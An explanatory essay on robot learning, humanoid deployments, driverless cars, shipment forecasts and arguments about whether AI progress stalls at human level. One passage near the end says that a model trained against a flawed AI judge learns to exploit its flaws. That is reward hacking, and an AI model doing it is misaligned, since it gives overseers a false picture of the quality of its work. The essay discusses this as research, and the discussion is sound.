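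People's sense of touch can also be recorded. *TouchScale* (2026) reports that training on 500 hours of human vision and touch raised a robot's success on four tasks from 22.5% to 57.5%. In *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), software trained on 1,000 hours of touch data raised success on five tasks from 55.9% to 69.8%, and 5,000 hours raised it to 82.2%. Touch data can also help a robot without touch sensors. *Spark-0* (2026) reports that training on 1,000 hours of recorded human touch improved the performance of a simulated robot that used only cameras from 52.5% to 71.7%, perhaps because it learned to infer force from what it saw. On a real robot with touch sensors, the gain was smaller, from 44% to 52%.

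These gains don't always carry over to new objects. In *SoTa* (2026), touch improved all three tasks with familiar objects. With unfamiliar ones, it helped with boxes, didn't help with plugs and made the robot worse at picking up cups. The robot had trained on only one object per task, so a wider variety of objects might solve this. Brooks was right that cameras miss something important, but researchers have begun to give robots a sense of touch sooner than his essay would suggest.

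### Precision

A robot folding a towel can be a centimetre off, but assembling a machine usually requires far more precision. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a simulated robot arm needs as the tolerance shrinks. In one task, it had to insert a square peg into a hole with a clearance of 4 to 10 mm. For each clearance, a success-rate law describes how the robot improves with more demonstrations:

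log(1 − SR) = a · log N + b

SR is the success rate, so 1 − SR is the failure rate, and N is the number of demonstrations. The values of a and b come from fitting the formula to the results. A precision law then gives the number of demonstrations needed to reach a chosen success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

P is the tolerance (here, the clearance), and m and n are again fitted values. The constant c is the finest tolerance the system can approach. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without limit and N grows even faster.

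The paper doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the results show what it must be. At 10 mm, a is −0.72 and b is 5.08. With 1,000 demonstrations, natural logarithms would give an impossible failure rate of 111%, while base 2 gives 23%. In base 2, the logarithm of a 50% failure rate is −1, so the success-rate law gives:

- **10 mm:** log N = (−1 − 5.08) / −0.72 = 8.44, so N is about 350.
- **4 mm:** log N = (−1 − 1.35) / −0.19 = 12.37, so N is about 5,300.

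For the same success rate, the precision law has m = 8.59, n = 7.62 and c = 2.35 mm, which gives about 430 demonstrations at 10 mm and 7,300 at 4 mm. These counts differ from the success-rate law's because Xu and colleagues fitted the precision law to estimates from the success-rate law, and the second fit smooths them. Under both laws, 4 mm takes 15 to 17 times as many demonstrations as 10 mm. Both figures for 4 mm are extrapolations, since the training sets listed in the paper go up to only 2,000 demonstrations. Extending the laws further, to 90% success at 4 mm, gives more than 25 million demonstrations. That number is too far beyond the data to take literally, but it suggests that collecting more of the same data won't work.

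Improving the robot's sensors or its teacher works better, because c depends on both. Without the camera on its wrist, the robot can't see the gap between peg and hole as clearly, and c rises from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. The original teacher was a program that paused at the hole and made small corrections. It succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm, but its corrections were hard to learn from because similar camera images were followed by different movements. Another program pushed the peg straight in and succeeded only about half the time. When Xu and colleagues trained the robot on only that program's successes, c fell to 1.27 mm.

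These results come from simulation and pure imitation, so robots that practise through reinforcement learning may follow a different law. Factories can also use conventional control software, which has long achieved high precision without demonstrations by calculating movements from a model of the robot and its surroundings. A learned policy could bring a part close to its destination and leave the last few millimetres to this software.

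### Changing conditions

Parts and cameras can be kept in fixed positions in a factory, but not in a home. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 robot policies handle changes during simulated tasks, using 8,000 pairs of trials for each policy. Both trials in a pair began with identical movements, but in one, something changed as the gripper approached an object. For example, the object moved or the camera shifted.

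Success rates fell by 11 to 26 percentage points. MolmoAct2, which performed best under the changes, dropped from 80.3% to 66.9%. Moving the object or its destination and changing what the camera saw generally lowered success the most, while new lighting usually mattered less. Part of the problem could be that many policies carry out several movements before using a new camera image, but updating the image more often didn't close the gap at any interval tested. The test didn't include π0.7 or GPT-6 Astra. Astra has shown that it can detect mistakes and try another approach, though far too slowly for most jobs.

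*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,331 trials on a real robot arm controlled by π0, an older Physical Intelligence model. The trials varied the object's position, the camera's viewpoint and the height of the table. Position mattered most, then viewpoint, then height, even though the untrained positions were only about 15 cm from the trained ones. When several things changed at once, the effects roughly added up. That makes failures easier to predict, but it also means the drops in performance would add up in a new home, where almost everything differs from the robot's training. Extra demonstrations didn't reliably help, and performance at some positions got worse even with them.

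### Reliability over a long job

A robot can be good at every step of a job and still usually fail to finish it. Suppose the job has 50 steps, the robot succeeds at each one 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the result. If the failures are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. The table also shows how many failures to expect in an eight-hour shift if each step takes ten seconds:

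| Success per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Failures per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 36% | 58 |
| 99% | 61% | 29 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 3 |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 0.3 |

Recovering from mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If a robot that succeeds at 98% of its steps notices and fixes nine out of ten failures, only 0.2% of its steps end in failure, and it finishes the job 90% of the time. People can deal with the remaining failures. Ambi's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, according to Goldberg, and a person steps in. This works because a dropped package does little harm, but a robot lifting a patient out of bed would need to be far more reliable.

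Most published tests are too small to show this kind of reliability. Liao and colleagues note that researchers usually run fewer than 15 trials per task. Even a robot that succeeds in all 15 trials could have a true success rate of only 82%. To show with 95% confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, researchers would need about 3,000 consecutive successes.

### Hands, batteries, safety and cost

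Robot fingers wear out, and better software can't prevent that. According to Brooks, nobody has yet built jointed robot fingers that are robust, strong and durable enough for industrial work. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups, which can do many jobs but can't replace a human hand everywhere. The experiments with touch and human video show what jointed hands can learn, but not how long they would last in a factory.

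Energy is a problem mainly for robots that move around, since a robot arm that stays in one place can be plugged in. A humanoid that uses 500 watts and carries a 2-kilowatt-hour battery can work for four hours, and a larger battery adds weight. People save energy by storing some of it in their tendons from one step to the next, whereas most humanoids use powerful motors to stay balanced. Employers can still cover long shifts by swapping batteries or charging robots in turns, but this adds to the cost.

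Those motors also make a fall dangerous, because the legs can swing with great force when they lose contact with the ground. The danger grows with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and, by Brooks's calculation, needs at least eight times as much energy to stay balanced. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized walking robot. Someone apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics replied under his essay that robots can work in areas separate from people for now, and gave a "conservative" estimate of 24 months, or about September 2027, for a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry. Wheels would avoid much of the danger, and Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, expects many future "humanoids" to have them.

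Brooks also doubts that robots will become cheap the way computers did. Chips improved because engineers could keep shrinking their parts, but a machine that lifts heavy objects can't shrink much. In an interview quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), he suggests that prices might eventually fall about fourfold. Mass production could lower prices without shrinking the parts, and a robot's lifespan and need for supervision may matter more than its purchase price. A $60,000 robot that works 4,000 hours a year costs $5 an hour if it lasts three years and $15 if it lasts one, before electricity, repairs and human help. Supervision by a person earning $30 an hour adds $3 an hour to the cost of each robot if that person can look after ten, and $15 if they can manage only two.

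## Robots in factories, in homes and on roads

Companies have begun to publish figures on how fast robots work in real workplaces, how many hours they run and how often someone has to help them. Most humanoid robots in use do one simple job at half a person's speed or less, although some are nearly as fast as people on a few narrow jobs. Driverless cars are much further along than humanoid robots.

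### Factories and warehouses

In January 2026 the Chinese company UBTech said its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. The robot moves parts, stacks boxes and looks for defects, but a person has to change its hands between some tasks. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027.

Kuavo robots, made by Leju Robotics, work at a similar speed for ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that they take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and succeed more than 98% of the time. At that pace, a 2% failure rate would mean about two failures an hour for each robot. The robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily.

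A slow robot can compensate by working longer hours. A robot working at 40% of a person's speed would match one eight-hour shift by working 20 hours a day. But about a dozen Kuavo robots logged only around 1,000 hours in their first year, while handling 60,000 parts. If the 1,000 hours is their combined total, as the number of parts suggests, each robot worked the equivalent of about two working weeks.

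Figure 02, a humanoid from the American company Figure AI, worked longer hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months it placed parts in welding fixtures for more than 30,000 cars, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену*. Figure put the total at 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or one every 50 seconds, always in the same operation. The robot tended to overheat, and its tightly packed forearms were hard to repair. In June 2026 its successor, Figure 03, started a more varied job at the plant, sorting mixed parts onto carts in the right order.

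Vedomosti also gives success rates for several other robots:

| Robot | Job | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HMND 01 Alpha | Moving 60 containers an hour at a Siemens factory | Over 90% |
| Apollo 2 | Trials at two Mercedes-Benz factories | 96% |
| Digit | Moving containers in warehouses | About 98% |
| Agibot G2 | Work on an electronics production line | 99.99% |

The jobs differ too much for a fair ranking, but the G2's result shows that a robot can be very reliable at a fixed task. It performed 64,828 operations during a 64-hour broadcast in June 2026, and its success rate implies only six or seven failures. Other robots can still fail when conditions change slightly. Reuters, cited by Vedomosti, describes a robot that learned an operation at one workstation but failed at the next, where the equipment, layout and lighting differed slightly. Staff at a robot training centre in the Chinese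 city of Liuzhou told Reuters in August that their machines sorted boxes and packed products at about 20% of human speed.

In May 2026 Figure staged a ten-hour contest between its humanoid robot, Figure 03, and an intern named Aimé. Each had to pick up packages and put them on a moving belt with the barcode facing down. The intern won by 12,924 packages to 12,732, according to a post by Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, which ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reproduces. The intern averaged 2.79 seconds per package and the robot 2.83. His average includes breaks for lunch and the toilet, so he worked faster than that between them. He finished with blisters and a very sore forearm. Adcock predicted that no human would ever win again.

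The score didn't measure accuracy. Vedomosti's reporter watched for five minutes and saw the robot misplace two packages, or about 2% of the packages it would handle in that time at its average speed. According to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, the roboticist Ayanna Howard noticed similar mistakes in an earlier livestream and pointed out that the robots were doing only one small part of package sorting.

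That livestream eventually lasted 200 hours. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three robots handled 249,560 packages without a hardware failure. This was an impressive test of endurance, but the robots probably took turns rather than each working the full 200 hours. Together they averaged one package every 2.9 seconds, about the speed of a single robot in the contest.

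### Human help and work in the home

Some robots that appear to work alone have people watching over them remotely. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence (2026) published reports from two companies that use its models on paying jobs. One of them, Ultra, uses robots to pack online orders in American warehouses, and one robot completed a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, a person had to help for about 17 minutes in eight hours. At that rate, one helper could support at most 27 robots, and fewer in practice because several may need help at once.

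The other company, Weave, uses robots to fold customers' clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Its remote specialists step in when a robot can't produce a presentable fold. Including Weave's own recordings in the model's initial training halved interventions per load and cut repeated failed grasps by 42%. Both companies reported their own results and have an interest in making them look good, but their robots handled real orders and laundry, which vary much more than parts in a welding fixture.

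Weave is using the laundromat to prepare its robots for homes, where there is far less evidence of robots doing useful work. Physical Intelligence has tested its models in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but following a few instructions is much easier than keeping house for a year. A laundromat can spread the cost of a robot and its remote helpers over many customers, whereas a family may have only a few loads a week. Remote helpers also raise privacy concerns because they need to see inside the home.

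The home robots that already sell in large numbers each do one job. Manufacturers made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). Robot vacuums avoid most of the difficulty of housework because they don't have to pick up objects.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest American driverless car service. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's regional estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles (listed in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*).

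The most detailed records come from California, where companies must report to a state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives these figures for July to September:

| Measure | California, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rides | 4.08 million |
| Distance driven | 33.3 million miles |
| Distance without a passenger | 47.9% |
| Stops for remote help | 161,824, or one every 206 miles |
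| Collisions | 201, or 6.0 per million miles |

The collision rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has published comparable data. The rate counts any contact, however slight, so it can't be compared with ordinary crash statistics, which leave out many minor collisions. Waymo's own researchers have published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

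This took a long time. Google started the project in 2009, and in 2015 it gave a passenger a ride on public roads with nobody else in the car. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020, and reaching 14 cities took almost six more years. Growth is still uneven. In California, Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026, and third-quarter rides were 3% below the previous quarter's, even though September set a monthly record.

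Humanoid robots could enter workplaces faster than self-driving cars reached the roads, because a misplaced package does less harm than a car crash and learning methods are much better than in 2009. But Waymo needed all those years to automate one kind of work, using a vehicle that carmakers already knew how to mass-produce. Developers of a general-purpose robot would have to show that it works in many jobs.

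### How fast robots could spread

Shipments of humanoid robots are growing quickly from a small base. The research firm IDC counted about 18,000 worldwide in 2025, six times as many as the year before (CGTN, 2026). It counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026 (Koetsier, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*, 2026). More than 19,000 of those went to customers in China (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026).

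City News Service gives an expected total of 62,500 humanoid robot shipments for 2026. It describes this and the 2025 figure of 18,000 as domestic Chinese shipments, but 18,000 is IDC's number for the whole world. For 2026, Counterpoint Research forecasts just over 50,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, and the firm SAG forecasts nearly 60,000, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*.

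Growth from 18,000 to 62,500 is a factor of about 3.5. The table shows what would happen if shipments kept multiplying at that rate, which is an exercise in arithmetic and not a forecast. For comparison, it also shows the steady growth needed to reach IDC's latest forecast of 750,000 in 2030, which Webtekno's *İnsansı Robot Sevkiyatında %432'lik Rekor Artış* reports. The last column shows how many humanoids the supply of precision gearboxes could support, based on Denain and Rivière's estimates:

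| Year | 3.5-fold growth continues | IDC's forecast | Gearbox limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 62,500 | 62,500 | 500,000 |
| 2027 | 217,000 | 116,000 | – |
| 2028 | 754,000 | 217,000 | 1 million |
| 2029 | 2.6 million | 403,000 | – |
| 2030 | 9.1 million | 750,000 | 1.5–3 million |

In the second column, shipments pass 10 million a year just over four years after 2026. At the slower pace that IDC's forecast implies, reaching that level takes about eight years.

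On the faster path, robot makers would probably run short of gearboxes around 2029. A robot's motors spin fast but with little force, so gearboxes at the joints slow the movement and make it stronger. A typical humanoid needs six of one precision type, and factories make about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 robots if nobody else used any. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. If demand surged, output could grow 10- to 30-fold, but robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many gearboxes each.

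Making 10 million humanoids a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. China can build a factory in six to nine months when speed is the priority, while Western countries usually need two years or more. If robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would clearly be achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible. Even 10 million humanoids would be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work.

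Weak demand could limit humanoid sales before supply does. Denain and Rivière argue that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Webtekno names China's government-funded "robot schools", which collect training data, as one of the main sources of demand. SAG, by contrast, classes more than 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 as industrial or commercial, up from about 50% a year earlier. That category could include many pilot projects, so it doesn't show how many robots earn back their cost. If the robots don't earn it back, orders could collapse once companies finish their trials.

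Company targets are a poor guide too. UBTech aimed to make 10,000 humanoids in 2026 but shipped only about 900 in the first half of the year, according to IDC figures reported by Webtekno. Average prices aren't clearly falling either. Webtekno reports a drop from $37,000 to $29,600 per robot, but IDC's revenue and shipment figures for all of 2025 imply an average of only about $24,000. The mix of small and full-sized robots probably explains much of the difference.

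### Could AI transform physical work without robots?

AI could make physical work more productive before robots can do it, by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note for the organisation Forethought, imagine workers carrying phones or other sensors that let an AI watch what they do and advise them in real time. The AI would also reorganise whole factories and coordinate large projects. They multiply three possible gains:

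- **Better individual work:** about 2 times, because the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- **Better-run companies:** about 3 times, based on the gap between top firms and average ones.
- **More manual workers:** about 2 times, as people whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work.

The product is 12, rounded to about 10. This estimate is probably too high, because the gains overlap. Top companies may do well partly because they already have better workers and machines, which AI advice can't supply. Many former office workers would also need training, or might refuse the work. But even a twofold or threefold gain would be enormous, and it would require no robots.

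AI could also speed up robot design. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology currently doubles in efficiency every one to four years, and a large supply of AI engineers might shorten that doubling time. Testing would still take time. An AI could redesign the Figure 02 robot's forearm in an afternoon, but the old forearm's weakness appeared during months of factory work.

If robots eventually did all physical work, including making more robots, their growing numbers could speed up production further. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. They estimate its initial speed partly from US manufacturing, which adds $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (their note prints billions by mistake). At that rate, factories could double their capital in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. As robots became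 cheaper to make, the doubling time would fall, eventually to days or weeks. They support the estimate of days or weeks with the breeding rates of fruit flies and rats. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls this weak evidence and recommends instead working out how hard specific technologies would be to build.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) makes a more careful case for the yearly doubling. He uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines replaced all its workers and it reinvested its output. He finds that it would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy can't do this because extra factories would have no one to staff them. Binder assumes no new technology, but he expects total production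 to take several years to double the first time.

Binder's conclusion depends on the claim that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots. GPT-6 Astra reasons extremely well but fails at plugs and walking, which shows that an AI can be excellent at reasoning and still control a body poorly. Binder could reply that Astra can't do every remote job either. He also argues that robot hardware is already good enough, which is doubtful while jointed hands still wear out quickly.

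Jones and Tonetti, two Stanford economists, expect much slower growth even if AI keeps automating more of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), each product depends on many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the scarcest ones, the "weak links", limit total output. In a simple version with two tasks, output is:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

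Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, and σ measures how easily one task can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. With one unit of each task, Y is 0.5. If machines then do an unlimited amount of the first task, Y rises only to 1.

Jones and Tonetti project that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, they project that growth will explode, but not until around 2060. Both projections are based on past data, including estimates of past automation they got by asking ChatGPT. AI that could do all intellectual work would be a sharper break from the past than either scenario.

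Binder accepts that some tasks may resist automation but thinks they would matter less than this, because people freed from other work could move into them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. Ultra's warehouse robots, for example, each need a person's help 3.6% of the time, so one person can keep many of them running. But this only helps with jobs that robots can nearly do already. City News Service expects it to take at least another eight years before humanoids can wire, weld and paint cars.

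## Arguments for and against a stall at human level

AI could improve quickly, learn to do physical work and still stop improving once it is about as capable as people. Arguments for such a stall usually depend on one of three claims: that a model can't surpass the people whose text it learns from, that people can't train a model to do work they can't judge, or that extra intelligence eventually brings little benefit.

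In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between the AI risk writers Tsvi and Abram, Abram says it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. By his rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like an elementary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student a year later. Nothing in that sequence suggests that progress will stop at the level of the best human. Tsvi replies that people produced nearly all the data, so it would make perfect sense for progress to stop within the human range. Abram concedes that this defeats the simple version of his argument.

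### Can a model surpass the people it learns from?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, so human ability may seem to limit what the model can learn. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the primes. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first and must factorise it to predict the rest. Similarly, a model predicting the results section of a paper has to work out findings that the scientists only had to report. Training therefore continues to reward improvement after a model reaches human level.

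A model may still not improve that far. Commenters on the post objected that a perfect score on a task reveals little about the score a real system will reach, and Yudkowsky himself doesn't expect GPT models to factorise large numbers. Such passages are also rare, so getting them right would barely lower a model's average error. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the post that a text predictor would become much smarter than a person in the limit. But he thought the training objective alone isn't enough to tell how a model does its most useful thinking.

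A model can also beat its teachers by averaging out their errors. Suppose three chess players vote on each move, and each finds the best move 60% of the time and makes mistakes independently. A majority finds it when all three do (0.6³ = 21.6%) or when exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%), so the vote is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, it is right about 98% of the time. The method fails when the players share their mistakes. If they all learned from the same bad book and go wrong in the same positions, the vote is right 60% of the time, however many players vote.

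A model trained on many players' games learns how often they choose each move. If it chose moves at those rates, it would play like an average of its sources, which can't be better than the best of them. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the model favor the most common move, much as a vote would. The usual method raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and then rescales the results to add up to one. If players choose the best move 40% of the time and two bad moves 30% each, a temperature of 0.1 raises the best move's share to 90%.

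In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained three small models to predict the next move from the written record of a game, without giving them the rules. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against a chess program of known strength. At a temperature close to zero, the first two models both reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where one player's blunder can decide the game.

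The third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than error rate. The games in the 1500 set were also less varied, so a vote had less to correct. They stress that a model's ability to remove errors is not evidence that it can find solutions beyond any human expert.

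Models can draw on their sources in other ways too. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on statements by simulated experts about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the wrong answers were scattered and the right one recurred. Real people often share misconceptions, but a model can still do well if experts write more about what they know than other people do, since it can then learn law, for example, mainly from lawyers. A model may also combine facts when no single expert knew all of them.

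The ceiling for learning from human text is therefore much higher than one person's ability. Abram calls it the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. He adds that models can also infer rules from examples, citing an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unknown function and could sometimes write the code for it. Even a model that never went beyond this would know far more than any expert. Whether pure imitation would produce ideas that don't follow from existing ones is still an open question.

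### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need human answers to copy, so it looks like a way past the ceiling. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model anything new or only makes the model more reliable at what it could already do. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p:

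pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, pass@k measures reliability. With hundreds, it shows which problems the model can solve at all. An invented example with one easy and one hard problem shows how training can improve one and harm the other:

| Model | Success per attempt, easy | Success per attempt, hard | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
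| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when given one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base model had reasoned soundly at least once on most of them. They concluded that the training had sharpened abilities the base models already had. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems it could solve.

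The way a common training method assigns credit helps explain the result. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others:

A = (r − m) / (s + ε)

Here r is the attempt's reward (1 for success and 0 for failure), m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If every attempt fails, r and m are both zero, so A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight attempts in a group of eight more than 99% of the time.

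The first reply was that the training had been too short. Nvidia's ProRL project trained a small model for much longer. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) accept that long, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve, but their own method also uses a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, showed it the teacher's solutions and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied the new ideas, this result doesn't show that a model can find them alone.

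Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the earlier result to the step that usually comes before reinforcement learning, in which a model copies worked solutions. When they skipped that step with a 1-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When they included it, pass@1 still rose but pass@32 fell slightly. This can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped the copying step in their mathematics tests. Bansal and colleagues may also have allowed too few attempts, since some base models need more than 32 to catch up. Sharpening does still occur. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

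Reinforcement learning seems better at combining known skills than at inventing methods. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) first taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, models that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while those that knew both reached at least 95%, mainly by learning when to use each. None of the models invented another method. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy, but it also found that models trained on separate skills rarely combined them.

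Other experiments had more success with combinations. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The models then solved larger puzzles and found solutions with unfamiliar structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model's accuracy on these chains was 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

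*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests that reinforcement learning works if the model already succeeds occasionally, which would reconcile these findings. Qu taught three small models to perform two simple operations on strings of digits almost perfectly, then trained them by reinforcement learning to use both in sequence. Two models never succeeded and learned nothing. The third had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems beforehand, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate on new problems from zero to 48%. After seeing 100 worked examples of combined operations, one of the failed models succeeded 6% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 45%.

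If Qu is right, a model could keep advancing as long as each problem is only slightly harder than the last, because it can build on each success in the next round. A large jump in difficulty would stop it until someone supplied an example or an easier problem in between.

Even if reinforcement learning only sharpened existing abilities, the limit would be the base model's ability, which needn't match human ability. A base model that finds a certain proof once in a billion attempts would need about 700 million attempts for an even chance of success. Training that raised its success rate to one in ten would in theory only sharpen an existing ability, but in practice it would make that ability usable for the first time. All the experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters. OpenAI's much larger systems had solved several decades-old mathematical problems by October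 2026, so their limit is above what mathematicians had managed on those problems.

### When people can't judge the answer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and when a person assigns it, training gives a model no incentive to do better than that person can recognise. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, call this an "impenetrable ceiling" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). For example, experienced managers might rate a model's business advice during training. If the model proposed a better strategy that the managers considered foolish, they would rate it poorly and the model would learn to avoid it. Abram expects the real ceiling to be even lower, because companies often collect ratings in a hurry and then train another model that imitates them imperfectly.

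This ceiling is higher than the one for imitation, since people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. It disappears for verifiable tasks. A proof checker only tests whether each step follows from the previous ones, so it can check a proof that no mathematician would have thought of. According to Silver and Sutton, the Google DeepMind program AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by working with such a checker.

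For other work, one proposal is to use models as judges. They cost little and may improve as the models they judge improve. They can also be badly wrong, as the Center for AI Safety's AI judge was about freelance projects. Asking several models to vote helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may make the same ones. Training a model against a flawed judge is worse than measuring it with one, because the model learns to exploit the flaws.

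Researchers at OpenAI proposed another method, debate, in 2018. Two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a person decides who won. If one model's thousand-step argument contains an error, the other can point to the faulty step, and the person only has to check that step. This could let people judge work well beyond their own ability if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. That is plausible for a proof or a program, but a dispute over a company's strategy may have no single step to check, and the more persuasive model could win with the worse case.

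Silver and Sutton prefer to reward models for outcomes in the world, which can correct errors that every human judge shares. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. They point out that a model trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago would have thought about physics in Newton's terms, and that people progressed beyond Newton by forming and testing hypotheses.

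But outcomes can be slow and noisy. To detect reliably that a new treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 52%, a trial needs about 10,000 patients in each group. The right measure may also be hard to find, since a tutor rewarded for exam results might teach only exam technique. The claim about judging is therefore strongest in fields such as management and policy, where experts disagree and results take years. Progress in those fields could slow near human level even while AI keeps improving quickly at mathematics and programming.

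### Learning from far less experience

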